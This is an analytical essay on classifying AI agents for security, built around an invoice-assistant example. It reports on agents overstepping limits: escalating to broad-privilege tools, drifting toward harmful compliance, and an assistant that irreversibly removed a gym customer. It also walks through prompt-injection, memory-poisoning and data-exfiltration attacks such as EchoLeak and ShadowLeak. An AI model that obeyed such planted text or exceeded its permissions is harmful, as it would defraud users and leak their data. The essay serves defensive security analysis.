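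Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, models and tools follow paths that developers wrote in advance, whereas in an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", which may explain some of the confusion in product descriptions.

The definitions differ over routers. Suppose a model labels every message sent to the accounts department as an invoice, a refund request or a general question, and does nothing else. Fixed code then handles each type of message.

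| System | Ou: does the model decide the control flow? | Willison: does the model run tools in a loop towards a goal? | Anthropic: workflow or agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | No | No | Workflow |
| Router | Yes, to a small degree | No, it makes one choice | Workflow |
| Version C | Yes | Yes | Agent |
| Version E | Yes | Yes | Agent |

Ou puts the router at the low end of a spectrum because the model picks the next step. Anthropic lists routing as a workflow because developers wrote every path a message can take. The disagreement hardly matters when the model is choosing between three inboxes, but it matters more when a payment program acts on the model's choice to "approve" or "reject", as in version F.

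All three definitions treat versions C and E alike, although C cannot alter any records and E can pay a fraudster, so they do not measure how much harm a system could do. They do describe well how engineers use the word "agent", and they settle whether version C counts as one, which OWASP's wording left open.

### Control flow or permissions?

A security team could fairly object that these definitions classify systems by control flow, when the harm a system can do depends on what it is allowed to do. Version F is a workflow in Anthropic's sense because its program always runs in the same order, yet it can send the company's money to a criminal. Version C can search any of the company's records in any order, but it cannot send anything to anyone. A policy that required approval steps for C but not for F would miss the more dangerous system.

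Stein's analysis supports the objection. Tools determine what an agent can do. A model may tend to make harmful choices in every product that uses it, but those choices damage other systems only if the product gives the model suitable tools.

Permissions can also be much more specific than a list of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for limits on which tools the model sees, when it may use them, what each call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much authority one agent may pass to another. For version E, the company could allow payments only after a supplier lookup, only to the account on file, and only up to 1,000 euros. E would then be less dangerous than an unrestricted F, even though E's model still picks its own steps. Such limits can also block legitimate calls and burden users, so the paper recommends that evaluations measure these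 effects as well as the attacks prevented.

Defenders of the control-flow definitions can reply that permissions only show what might happen. Assessors also have to judge what is likely, which is much harder when a model chooses the steps. Version B makes one lookup, so a tester has one path to check. If version C has five lookup tools and makes six calls, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, not counting variations in the searches themselves. Developers can't easily avoid this problem by listing the acceptable sequences. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the steps, so a team that could list them would be better off with a workflow.

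The order of steps can also change the result of an attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Hostile text succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when it arrived with the first tool result, but in only 2 of 20 when it arrived with the third. Newer models would give different rates, but a tester who had tried only the third position would have thought the system fairly safe.

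Models may also choose different tools after one fails. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three narrow-privilege tools and three broad ones. Any of the six could complete the task. For a question about a calendar, for example, a model might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens email and files. The researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with faults such as connection errors, and watched whether the model tried another narrow tool or moved to a broad one.

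Six of the eleven models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%. It chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, so a test in which every tool worked would have missed most of these cases.

This is good evidence that a model's choices are hard to test in advance, but it also supports the other side of the argument, because a model cannot pick an unnecessarily powerful tool if the developer has removed it. A predictable system can also be unsafe. A tester knows that version F can only pay or not pay, but F can still pay a false invoice. Permissions determine the worst possible outcome, while control flow affects how likely that outcome is and how well anyone can estimate the likelihood before the system goes live.

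### Measuring the effect of tools

Two experiments from 2026 allow a rough comparison between restricting an agent's tools and restricting its control flow.

In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) removed tools from agents in a simulated environment and reran the tasks to see which tools the agents needed. They define a tool's necessity as the probability of success with the tool minus the probability without it. In one example, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It succeeded 93% of the time with all its tools and 5% of the time without the tool for reading files, so that tool's necessity was 0.88.

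Removing the tools for running commands, deleting files and sending email made no measurable difference. The assistant had run commands in 31% of its attempts, but without that tool it read a copy of the logs instead. A company that granted permissions based on past use would have kept a dangerous tool the task didn't require.

Luo and colleagues then gave each group of similar tasks a small set of tools, chosen to limit what an attacker could reach from any one of them. The average number of tools fell from 45.7 to 9.9, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 78.2%. In tests on 486 prompt injection cases, agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with every tool available, compared with 6.1% with the small sets. In 6.8% of sessions, the system was unsure which set a task needed and had to ask the user about extra access.

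Some of the improvement was guaranteed because the experiment assumed that an agent could never call a tool it had not been granted. An agent that can run code might get around this limit. The more useful finding is that the restriction only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed, although the simulated tasks were less varied than real work.

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) kept the tools the same and changed the control flow. They connected four models to 122 real tools for tasks such as managing cloud servers, databases and email, and inserted malicious instructions into the agents' work. They tested two modes, one where the model chose each tool after seeing the previous result and one where it wrote a complete plan before starting. They ran 500 attacks on each model in each mode, without added defences.

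On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the model chose step by step and 79.05% when it planned first. The effect varied between models. GPT-5's rate fell from 90.2% to 71.2%, while DeepSeek-v3's rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%.

Restricting the tools therefore prevented about nine in ten of the harmful outcomes, and planning first prevented about one in eight. The two teams used different models, attacks and measures of success, so the exact ratio means little. Planning first is also a mild restriction, because the model still writes the plan and keeps all its tools. A fixed workflow like version B is stricter, because a manipulated model has no tools to call. But for a team that needs an agent, the results suggest removing unnecessary tools before changing the order of steps.

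More powerful tools do not necessarily make an attack more likely to succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents with tools for a particular field (such as shopping or finance), 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents.

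Coding agents had the lowest rate even though they could run commands. The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training. Contestants also chose their own targets, and the harmful actions differed between settings, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the tools. They also count every success equally. One scenario involved marking an important email as read and another putting a backdoor into a program, which could do far more damage.

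Attack success rates also change quickly. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach rose to 78.6% by the 200th. By July, according to The Decoder, its successor Claude Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. These were different tests, but Anthropic also reports large gains for Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browser use. A rule based on current attack success rates could be out of date within months, but a tool that can empty a bank account can still do so when a better model uses it.

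Removing tools has a limit too. The attacks that still succeeded against Luo and colleagues' restricted agents were concentrated in tasks that required changing something. Version E has such a task and must keep its payment tool, so any further protection has to come from limits on each payment.

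## What does memory between sessions add?

Persistent memory is the second of OWASP's three features of an agent. Comparing versions C and D of the invoice assistant shows the effect of memory alone, because both have the same read-only lookups and only D keeps its own notes.

### Four places to keep information

"Memory" can mean at least four things in an AI system, and they differ mainly in who can add to them.

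| Where the information is | Who can add to it | Does it outlast the session? | Is it persistent memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context window, which is all the text a model can take in at one time | Anyone whose text enters the session | No | No |
| A retrieval store written by people, such as the supplier register | Staff with access | Yes | No, because people put the information there |
| A store the system writes itself, such as D's notes | The system, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Yes | Yes |
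| A store shared between users or agents | Any session or agent that can write to it | Yes | Yes, if the system writes to it |

An attacker can plant false information in any of these, and OWASP's entry on memory poisoning, ASI06, covers them all, but some are much easier to reach. A fraudster who wants false bank details in the supplier register has to break into it or persuade an employee to enter them. The fraudster may only need to send an invoice to get them into D's notes, because D reads invoices and chooses what to write down. A system's ability to write to a store therefore matters more than its ability to read it, because writing can let a stranger add information without going through the people who maintain the store.

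Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, demonstrated this with email assistants. In earlier attacks, the attacker had to reach the memory store or talk to the agent directly, but in theirs the attacker only had to send an email. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

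When clerks share a memory store, a note from one clerk's session can mislead another clerk. In tests on ten agents, *MemPoison* (2026) found that false memories did more damage when they came from other agents or tools than when they came from the user's input.

Some systems have persistent memory without any feature of that name. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts files and databases as persistent memory, because an agent can write to them in one session and read them in another. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a coding agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted a rule telling the agent to add code that prints the user's private key. It complied in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones, apparently because the code was already in the project.

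Version E could have the same problem even if the company deleted E's notes every evening. E can look up past payments, so a fraudulent payment on Monday would make the same account look familiar on Tuesday.

### How a false note reaches a later session

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide an attack on memory into three stages: the system saves a false memory, retrieves it later and uses it. With version D, it could happen like this:

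1. In March, a fraudster sends an invoice. Hidden text in it states that a printing firm, a real supplier, has a new bank account, and asks the assistant to remember the number.
2. The model writes a normal summary for the clerk and saves the number in its notes as a fact about the printing firm.
3. The clerk rejects the invoice and closes the session, but the note remains.
4. In April, another clerk opens a genuine invoice from the printing firm. The harness finds the note about that supplier and adds it to the model's input.
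5. The model warns that the account number on the invoice is out of date and recommends the one in its notes. The clerk pays the fraudster.

The second clerk never saw the March invoice, and everything in the April one was genuine. The false number may also seem more credible than it did in March, because it now comes from the assistant's own notes.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack of this kind on Google's Gemini chatbot, recorded in a public database of AI incidents as OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains that Gemini generally did not save memories while processing an untrusted document. Hidden instructions in the document got around this by delaying the save until the user's next reply, so that Gemini treated the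 save as the user's own request. It recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The likelihood rating is reasonable, because the user had to open a hostile document and keep chatting, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory. The low impact rating is harder to justify, because a false memory could concern someone's health or savings. Embrace The Red recommends that Gemini ask users to confirm each new memory.

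### What a single-session test misses

A tester who gave D the March invoice would see an accurate summary, and one who gave the April invoice to a fresh copy of D would also see nothing wrong. The failure appears only if the tester runs both sessions in order and keeps the notes from the first for the second.

Xie and colleagues built 486 tests like this for shopping, travel and finance agents. In each test, they delivered the attack, ended the session, discarded the conversation and gave the agent an innocent task in a new session. On average across five models, 41.9% of attacks still succeeded, so deleting a conversation does not undo what the system saved from it. Attacks that planted false facts, which would include a false bank account for a supplier, succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 6.8% for those that planted false preferences.

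The later session can also look normal. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted rules in the memories of two agent systems, each run with two models. In one case, a note made the agent name the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement. In about 56% of the sessions after an agent had saved a rule from outside content, it made the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour, so a monitor looking for failed tasks or erratic steps would miss these cases. The test explicitly asked the agents to adopt a new working practice, so the figure does not measure how often agents save such rules.

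Planted rules can also persist across sessions. When Wang and colleagues put four unrelated sessions between the attack and the test, the share of saved rules that GPT-5 followed fell only from 70% to 60%. An investigator may therefore have to trace an April payment to a March invoice, which is possible only if the system recorded the source of each note and the company kept the logs.

Even a model that recognises an attack may leave it in place. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to reveal the private key in every trial by Gadgil and colleagues, but it never removed the planted rule. The rule would remain if the user later switched to a cheaper model that was easier to fool.

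### How often poisoning succeeds

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the saving stage with 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory for the assistant to save. They used an automated search to find wording that worked across many documents. They then tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions, without the original documents.

Systems retrieved the false memory for at least 90% of user requests related to it and at most 18% of unrelated ones. Once a related memory was in the model's input, it affected 42–85% of conversations and 60–89% of tasks where the model could act, depending on the model. With all three stages combined, related requests led to the attacker's result in 41–74% of conversations and 3–66% of tasks where the model could act.

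Much of the variation comes from the saving stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer mainly because it was selective about what it saved. It saved only 6.5% of the false memories meant to cause actions, but when the researchers supplied such a memory, the memory affected 60% of the related tasks.

The researchers also tried warning the model, in the developer's instructions, not to save memories in response to requests in outside documents. The table gives the share of false memories about conversation (such as a user's preferences or beliefs) that each model saved.

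| Model | No defence | With the best-tuned warning | Same warning, after the attack was adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% |

The warning worked very well against the original attack but failed badly on one of these four models once the attacker adapted to it. A company that tested only the original attack would overestimate its protection.

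Torres and colleagues set a policy on what the agent may save and screened each memory before the model saw it. Without these checks, their agents saved about 98% of the false memories, and about 60% later influenced a task. The checks made the attack much less successful and only slightly reduced the agents' usefulness. However, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely makes agents better at long tasks as well as easier to poison, so stricter saving can make them worse at those tasks.

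The success rates also depend on the kind of store. Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to use untrusted text to make Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex overwrite their own instruction files, although they tried this only in early exploration. Coding agents may protect their instruction files more carefully than an email assistant protects its notes. A 98% success rate on one product is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another.

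### Is memory enough on its own?

If a chatbot remembers its user's preferences, outsiders could use that memory to bias its later advice, even if it has no access to other systems. Companies are already trying to do this. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages and in emails. The buttons opened the user's chatbot with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks one of these buttons, forgets about it, and weeks later signs a large contract on the chatbot's biased recommendation.

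Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and notes that their effectiveness varied between chatbots. But experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory, once saved, often influences later conversations. Starting a new chat, the usual remedy for a bad answer, doesn't help. Genuine memories can also cause problems. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether they leak into unrelated subjects or make a chatbot agree too readily with its user.

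The case against separate treatment is that this chatbot takes no actions. A person reads every answer and can check it before signing a contract. Biased search results can also mislead someone for weeks, and nobody requires approval for each result. Many of the extra measures for agents would serve no purpose here, because the chatbot makes no payments and has no privileges in other systems.

A rule based on tools instead of memory would not consistently exclude chatbots like this one. In ChatGPT, the model saves a memory by calling a tool, whereas in products built on Mem0, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. Two chatbots that behave alike could therefore be classified differently.

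On balance, memory alone justifies extra precautions for the memory itself, but not all the precautions an agent needs. Developers should test across sessions, record the source of each memory, and let users inspect and delete what the system has saved. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Spain's data protection authority similarly asks in its guidance on agents for memory to be kept separate between users and purposes, with time limits and a way to erase personal data. A chatbot with memory doesn't need its own identity or a person to approve each answer. Those measures become relevant when the system can also act, as E can.

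### Drift after approval

Memory can also change a system's behaviour without an attacker. Sotiropoulos points out that companies increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of fine-tuning (training a model further on selected examples). This shift moves the risks of fine-tuning from a controlled process into live operation. A company can test a fine-tuned model before releasing it, but a note saved to memory may affect an agent's decisions the next day. An agent approved in January could behave quite differently by June, even with the same model and code.

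*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of drift in all seven models tested. The researchers gave agents lessons drawn only from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful web-browsing requests without the lessons and 50% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23%. Adding the same amount of neutral text had little effect, so the content of the lessons caused the drift, not the longer input.

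The researchers attribute the problem to lessons from completed tasks, which teach an agent how to proceed but never when to stop. Adding records of refusals reduced it, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

Other failures come from mixing up notes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in a medical practice that includes one diabetic patient's details in a reply to another. The researchers gave simulated office assistants the same test requests as the assistants' memories filled up, and compared the answers with those of a copy without memory. The rate of violations caused by memory rose to roughly 30–50% for assistants that searched widely through old notes, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for one that used only recent notes. The researchers had picked requests likely to cause trouble, so real rates would be lower,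 but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend.

Drift therefore depends on the design of the memory, and a company can limit it by discarding old notes. It can also restore an earlier copy of the memory or read the saved notes, which is much easier than finding out what a model learned in training. Automatic monitoring is less convenient. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught at least 97% of violations before the model answered, but its scores imply that about half of its warnings were false alarms.

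Approval rules can allow for some change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI in lending, notes that the EU's AI Act lets a high-risk system keep learning without counting as substantially modified if the developer defined the changes in the original assessment. The paper proposes a gate that checks every update before it takes effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more sceptical because the Act relies largely on reports made before a system goes on the market, when an agent has not yet learned anything from its work.

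The company could decide in advance that version D's notes may contain suppliers' names and account numbers but never instructions. That would prevent much of the drift that Zhao and colleagues found. It would not stop the fraudster's note from March, which contains only a supplier's name and an account number, so D would also have to check each new number against the supplier register before saving it.

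## What if the model only writes and another system acts?

OWASP's third feature of an agent is that it causes downstream consequences. Version F of the invoice assistant does this without tools or memory. Its model writes "approve" or "reject", and a separate payment program acts on that answer.

### An invoice and a frozen account

How much damage F can do depends mainly on the payment program. Suppose a fraudster's invoice gets the model to write "approve". If the program pays the account number on the invoice, the fraudster gets the money. If it pays only accounts in the supplier register, the same answer from the same model can at worst send a real supplier money for something the company never ordered. F gives an attacker fewer options than E, whose model can also choose the recipient and the amount, but a fraudster who writes the invoice chooses the amount even in F.

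A bank could build something similar to catch fraud. A model reads each customer's recent transactions, including the messages that senders attach to payments, and writes a score from 0 to 100. A rule in the bank's software freezes every account that scores above 80. Although the model cannot freeze accounts itself, a score of 81 leaves a customer unable to pay the rent. An outsider could cause a freeze deliberately by sending a customer a few small payments with messages that make the account look criminal.

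The bank would also freeze many accounts by mistake. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 customers are fraudsters, and the model gives a high score to 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of the honest customers. The rule then freezes 90 + 999 = 1,089 accounts, and about eleven in twelve belong to honest customers. If an employee had to check each case first, the same scores would produce a queue of 1,089 cases. The bank could switch between these arrangements by changing a few lines of ordinary code.

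### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

Even a program that only displays text can act on it. When an answer contains the web address of an image, the chat window may request the image from that address to display it. If the address contains a company's secrets, the request sends them to whoever owns the website, as a request from a tool that fetches web pages would.

The EchoLeak attack worked this way. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in early 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public sources:

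1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like normal business. Its instructions seem to address the employee, which helps it get past Microsoft's filter for hostile text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer that includes an image address with sensitive information inside it.
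4. The chat window requests the image automatically, and the information reaches the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click anything, and would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft also removed outside links from answers and limited which sites the window could contact, but the attack got around both safeguards. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used it.

The data therefore left when the model's output was displayed, not through a tool call. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. They say in their conclusion that Copilot can make network requests, but in their step-by-step account the chat window makes the request.

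Tools can still help an attacker collect the data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a hostile email triggered automatic tool calls that searched the user's inbox. The user then had to click a link to send the data out. Amazon fixed a similar weakness in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links. Willison (2025) considers EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

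### Is EchoLeak an agent hijack?

OWASP uses EchoLeak as its example for ASI01, agent goal hijack, the first entry in the Agentic list. "Goal hijack" is fair because the email turned Copilot from the employee's question to the attacker's purpose. "Agent" is harder to defend, since the attack didn't need Copilot to plan a series of steps, remember anything between sessions or use a tool to send the data.

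The people who studied the flaw classified it under the LLM list. In Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) calls Copilot a retrieval-based chatbot and considers prompt injection the best category. Reddy and Gujral assign the outgoing link to insecure output handling, the older name for LLM10. OWASP had not yet published the Agentic list, so neither could have chosen it. But the 2026 LLM list also covers this kind of flaw. According to Invicti, LLM10 now explicitly includes display programs that fetch outside content automatically. Lambros, who co-leads the LLM list, uses EchoLeak to illustrate LLM01 on Zenity's blog.

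The classification affects which defences a team considers. In its summary of ASI01, Fidelis Security, which sells threat-detection software, recommends treating all incoming text as untrusted and having a person check any change to an agent's plan or goal. Treating the text as untrusted would have helped against EchoLeak, but a reviewer would have had little to check, since Copilot only wrote an answer. Stricter limits on what the chat window could contact would have blocked the leak, and those belong under LLM10, the lowest-ranked entry in the component list.

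Microsoft (2025) lists several routes by which data can leak, including images, clickable links and tool calls. As part of its defence, it blocks known routes with fixed rules, which still work after an attacker has fooled the model.

An attack called ShadowLeak would be a clearer example of an agent hijack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers connected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web, to a Gmail inbox. An email contained a hidden instruction to find sensitive data and visit a web address that included that data. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent made the request itself from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might have no record of it.

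EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both begin with an email and send private data to a stranger, but a safer chat window would stop only EchoLeak. To stop ShadowLeak, a defender has to control where the agent can browse. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, on a scale that does not consider whether the product is an agent.

### Why misinformation rose in the 2026 list

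F can also pay a false invoice without any hidden instructions if the model misjudges it. OWASP covers such errors under LLM07, misinformation, which moved up the list because it ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote. OWASP explains that wrong answers now feed into automated decisions.

OWASP changed its definition of misinformation accordingly. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* described false or misleading information that appears credible. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the 2026 version, the information must appear credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. F and the bank's fraud score are automated workflows. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that invents a security flaw while reviewing code and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time.

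Voters may have underrated the risk because they were thinking about attackers. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Mend.io goes further and argues that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The incident record only weakly supports that claim, since frequent failures are not necessarily expensive.

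The record doesn't prove OWASP's explanation either. A wrong answer is rarely a software vulnerability, so most of the misinformation cases probably came from the database of AI harms rather than the vulnerability databases. The harm database could include cases where a person believed a wrong answer as well as cases where a program acted on one. The ranking is good evidence that wrong output often causes harm, but it cannot show how much of that harm came from automation.

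The 2026 OWASP list does contain useful advice for F. Citadelo (2026), a security-testing company, reports that OWASP recommends separating the jobs of making a claim, checking it and acting on it. In F, ordinary code could compare the supplier, account number and amount with the purchase order before the payment program receives the word "approve". That code cannot follow instructions hidden in an invoice's text.

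### Should consequences define an agent?

Lambros describes prompt injection, misinformation and improper output handling as "inert text until something downstream trusts it". If the danger begins with that trust, it seems natural to call every system whose output is trusted downstream an agent.

But every useful output has consequences. Counting only those that happen without a person in between excludes version A, but still includes a thermostat that turns on the heating and a spam filter that hides messages. If these systems were called agents, the word would not help a team decide whether to worry about planning, tools or memory.

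F is riskier than a thermostat. An engineer can test a thermostat across its whole temperature range, but F responds to text that strangers write, and nobody can test every possible invoice. Version A reads the same invoices, however, so this difference separates language models from simpler machines, not agents from components.

On the other side, a customer who cannot pay the rent has the same problem whether an agent or a fixed rule froze the account. A framework that reserved its precautions for agents would miss the harm caused by the rule. It would also be easy to evade. A company could remove E's payment tool, have the model write payment instructions, and let another program carry them out. A fraudster could still steal just as much.

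Some security guidance already considers what an AI system's output can lead to. Microsoft treats a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an action the user didn't intend. The Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre warns that relying too heavily on AI is a bigger problem when the output triggers automated workflows. Mend.io suggests asking what each component can write to and what lies downstream of it.

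A framework based only on harm would have to cover a lot of ordinary software, such as the fraud-scoring system a bank can use to freeze accounts without a language model. It would also give little guidance on preventing the harm. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the login-software company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that developers should focus on limiting what a model's credentials can reach. That is good advice for E, but F's model has no credentials, so F's developers need to limit the payment program instead.

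The consequences of a system's output are therefore a good reason to require precautions, but they should not be used to define an agent. Only some consequences should trigger precautions, because a thermostat's output also has consequences and doesn't need an approval step.

### Reversibility and speed

One way to narrow them is to ask whether anyone can undo the effect. *Input threats*, a guide from another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, refers to human checkpoints before irreversible steps, and Mend.io recommends a human check on anything irreversible.

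The test has to apply to the effect of a command rather than the command itself. The bank can unfreeze an account in seconds, but that doesn't undo a missed rent payment. The number of errors matters too, since correcting one wrongful freeze is easy but correcting 999 could take weeks.

Speed matters because people need time to notice an error and undo it. F could pay each invoice immediately or hold all approved invoices until the end of the day. Holding them requires no change to the model and gives the company several hours to cancel a false payment.

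| System | Can anyone undo the effect? | How soon does it happen? | What can a person check first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Yes, until the clerk pays | When the clerk acts | The invoice, if the clerk opens it |
| F, paying immediately | Only if the company can recover the money | Within seconds | Nothing |
| F, paying at the end of the day | Yes, until the payments go out | Within a day | The day's approved invoices |
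| Fraud score that freezes accounts | The freeze, but not always its effects | Within seconds | Nothing |
| Copilot during EchoLeak | No | When the answer appears | Nothing; the answer and the leak arrive together |
| Thermostat | Usually | Within minutes | Nothing, but little can go wrong |

Reversibility and speed distinguish the thermostat from F, while consequences alone could not. They also show that a small design change can matter more than whether a system is an agent.

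Maccherone, who doubted that excessive agency deserved its high rank, told ReversingLabs that advice about containing damage will lead companies to add more and more approval steps. Maccherone would rather they detected failures quickly, found the exact cause and let the system adapt. That approach could work well for F with end-of-day payments, because someone can still cancel a bad payment. It would not have helped an EchoLeak victim, because detecting a leak doesn't bring the data back.

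### Do human reviewers catch errors?

The usual remedy is to put a person between the output and the action, but this only works if that person would stop a mistake. If a clerk pays every invoice that version A describes as genuine, without opening any, A works like F, only more slowly.

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's test of approval prompts, in which only 13.6% of people refused a dangerous command. The command was on the screen, so missing information does not explain the result. A second reviewer might not help much. If two people each independently approved such a command 86.4% of the time, both would approve it about 75% of the time (0.864 × 0.864).

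Accurate models also make human review difficult, because their errors are rare. Suppose F receives 1,000 invoices, ten of them false, and the model rejects nine of the false ones and approves everything else. A clerk reviewing the approvals has to find one false invoice among 991. If the model improves, false approvals become even rarer, and the clerk has less reason to expect one.

Reviewers also need to see what will happen. Microsoft Outlook does this well, because Copilot can draft an email but the user must approve the text and send it. In EchoLeak, the employee had no such chance, because the attacker's email included an instruction that Copilot not mention it, and the chat window requested the image as soon as the answer appeared. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless list human review as a defence against almost every stage of the attack. Their comparison is theoretical, and human review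 could work only if someone inspected the raw answer, including the image address, before the window displayed it.

The model's explanation can make review worse. Sotiropoulos and colleagues warn that confident, polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions, but give no measurements. Fidelis Security recommends showing reviewers a plain summary of the risk instead of the agent's justification. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database-software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that checks on agents in live systems must happen outside the model. For F, the clerk should see the invoice beside the purchase order and the bank details on file, not just the model's reasons for approving the invoice.

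A company can test whether its reviewers are catching errors. It could secretly add false invoices to the clerk's queue, block payment on them, and count how many the clerk rejects. If the clerk approves nearly all of them, the company should treat the system as if nobody were reviewing its output.

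## How do other risk taxonomies divide the ground?

OWASP handles the boundary with two overlapping lists. Other bodies generally add a supplement on agents to broader rules, give agents their own category, or draw no line. They also differ in what they assess, which may be a deployed system, an organisation, an attack technique or a model.

### The five-country guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in four other countries published their joint guidance on adopting agents in May 2026. They assess the whole system that an organisation deploys, meaning the model together with its tools, data sources, memory and planning software. The guidance is a supplement, because the agencies want organisations to add agents to their existing security work. (Canada's own edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), dates from July,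 and the centre last changed the page in September.)

The agencies list four features that distinguish agentic systems from earlier systems built on language models: they accomplish goals that nobody has fully specified, act autonomously, direct their behaviour towards a goal and make long-term plans. One of the agencies' example goals, "Minimise downtime for this server", gives a measure of success but leaves the method open. The agencies also count access to tools and the privileges to use them among an agent's key attributes. They treat memory as a typical component but not a key attribute, so a chatbot would not become an agent by remembering its user's preferences.

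Version F of the invoice assistant fits neither of the agencies' definitions. The agencies describe generative AI as producing content for people to use or act on, and agentic AI as planning and acting without a person. F's output goes to a payment program rather than a person, and its model does not plan anything. F's developers could reasonably conclude that the guidance does not apply to them.

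The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

| Group | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up badly | A support agent relies on old permissions, and an attacker moves from it to the agents that handle refunds |
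| Behaviour | The agent does something its operators did not intend | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep passing vague subtasks to each other until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's false results |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an error | Several agents approve a payment, and their separate logs do not show which one was wrong |

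The accountability group fills a gap in both of OWASP's lists. The behaviour group covers failures without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied it to a real case in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal.

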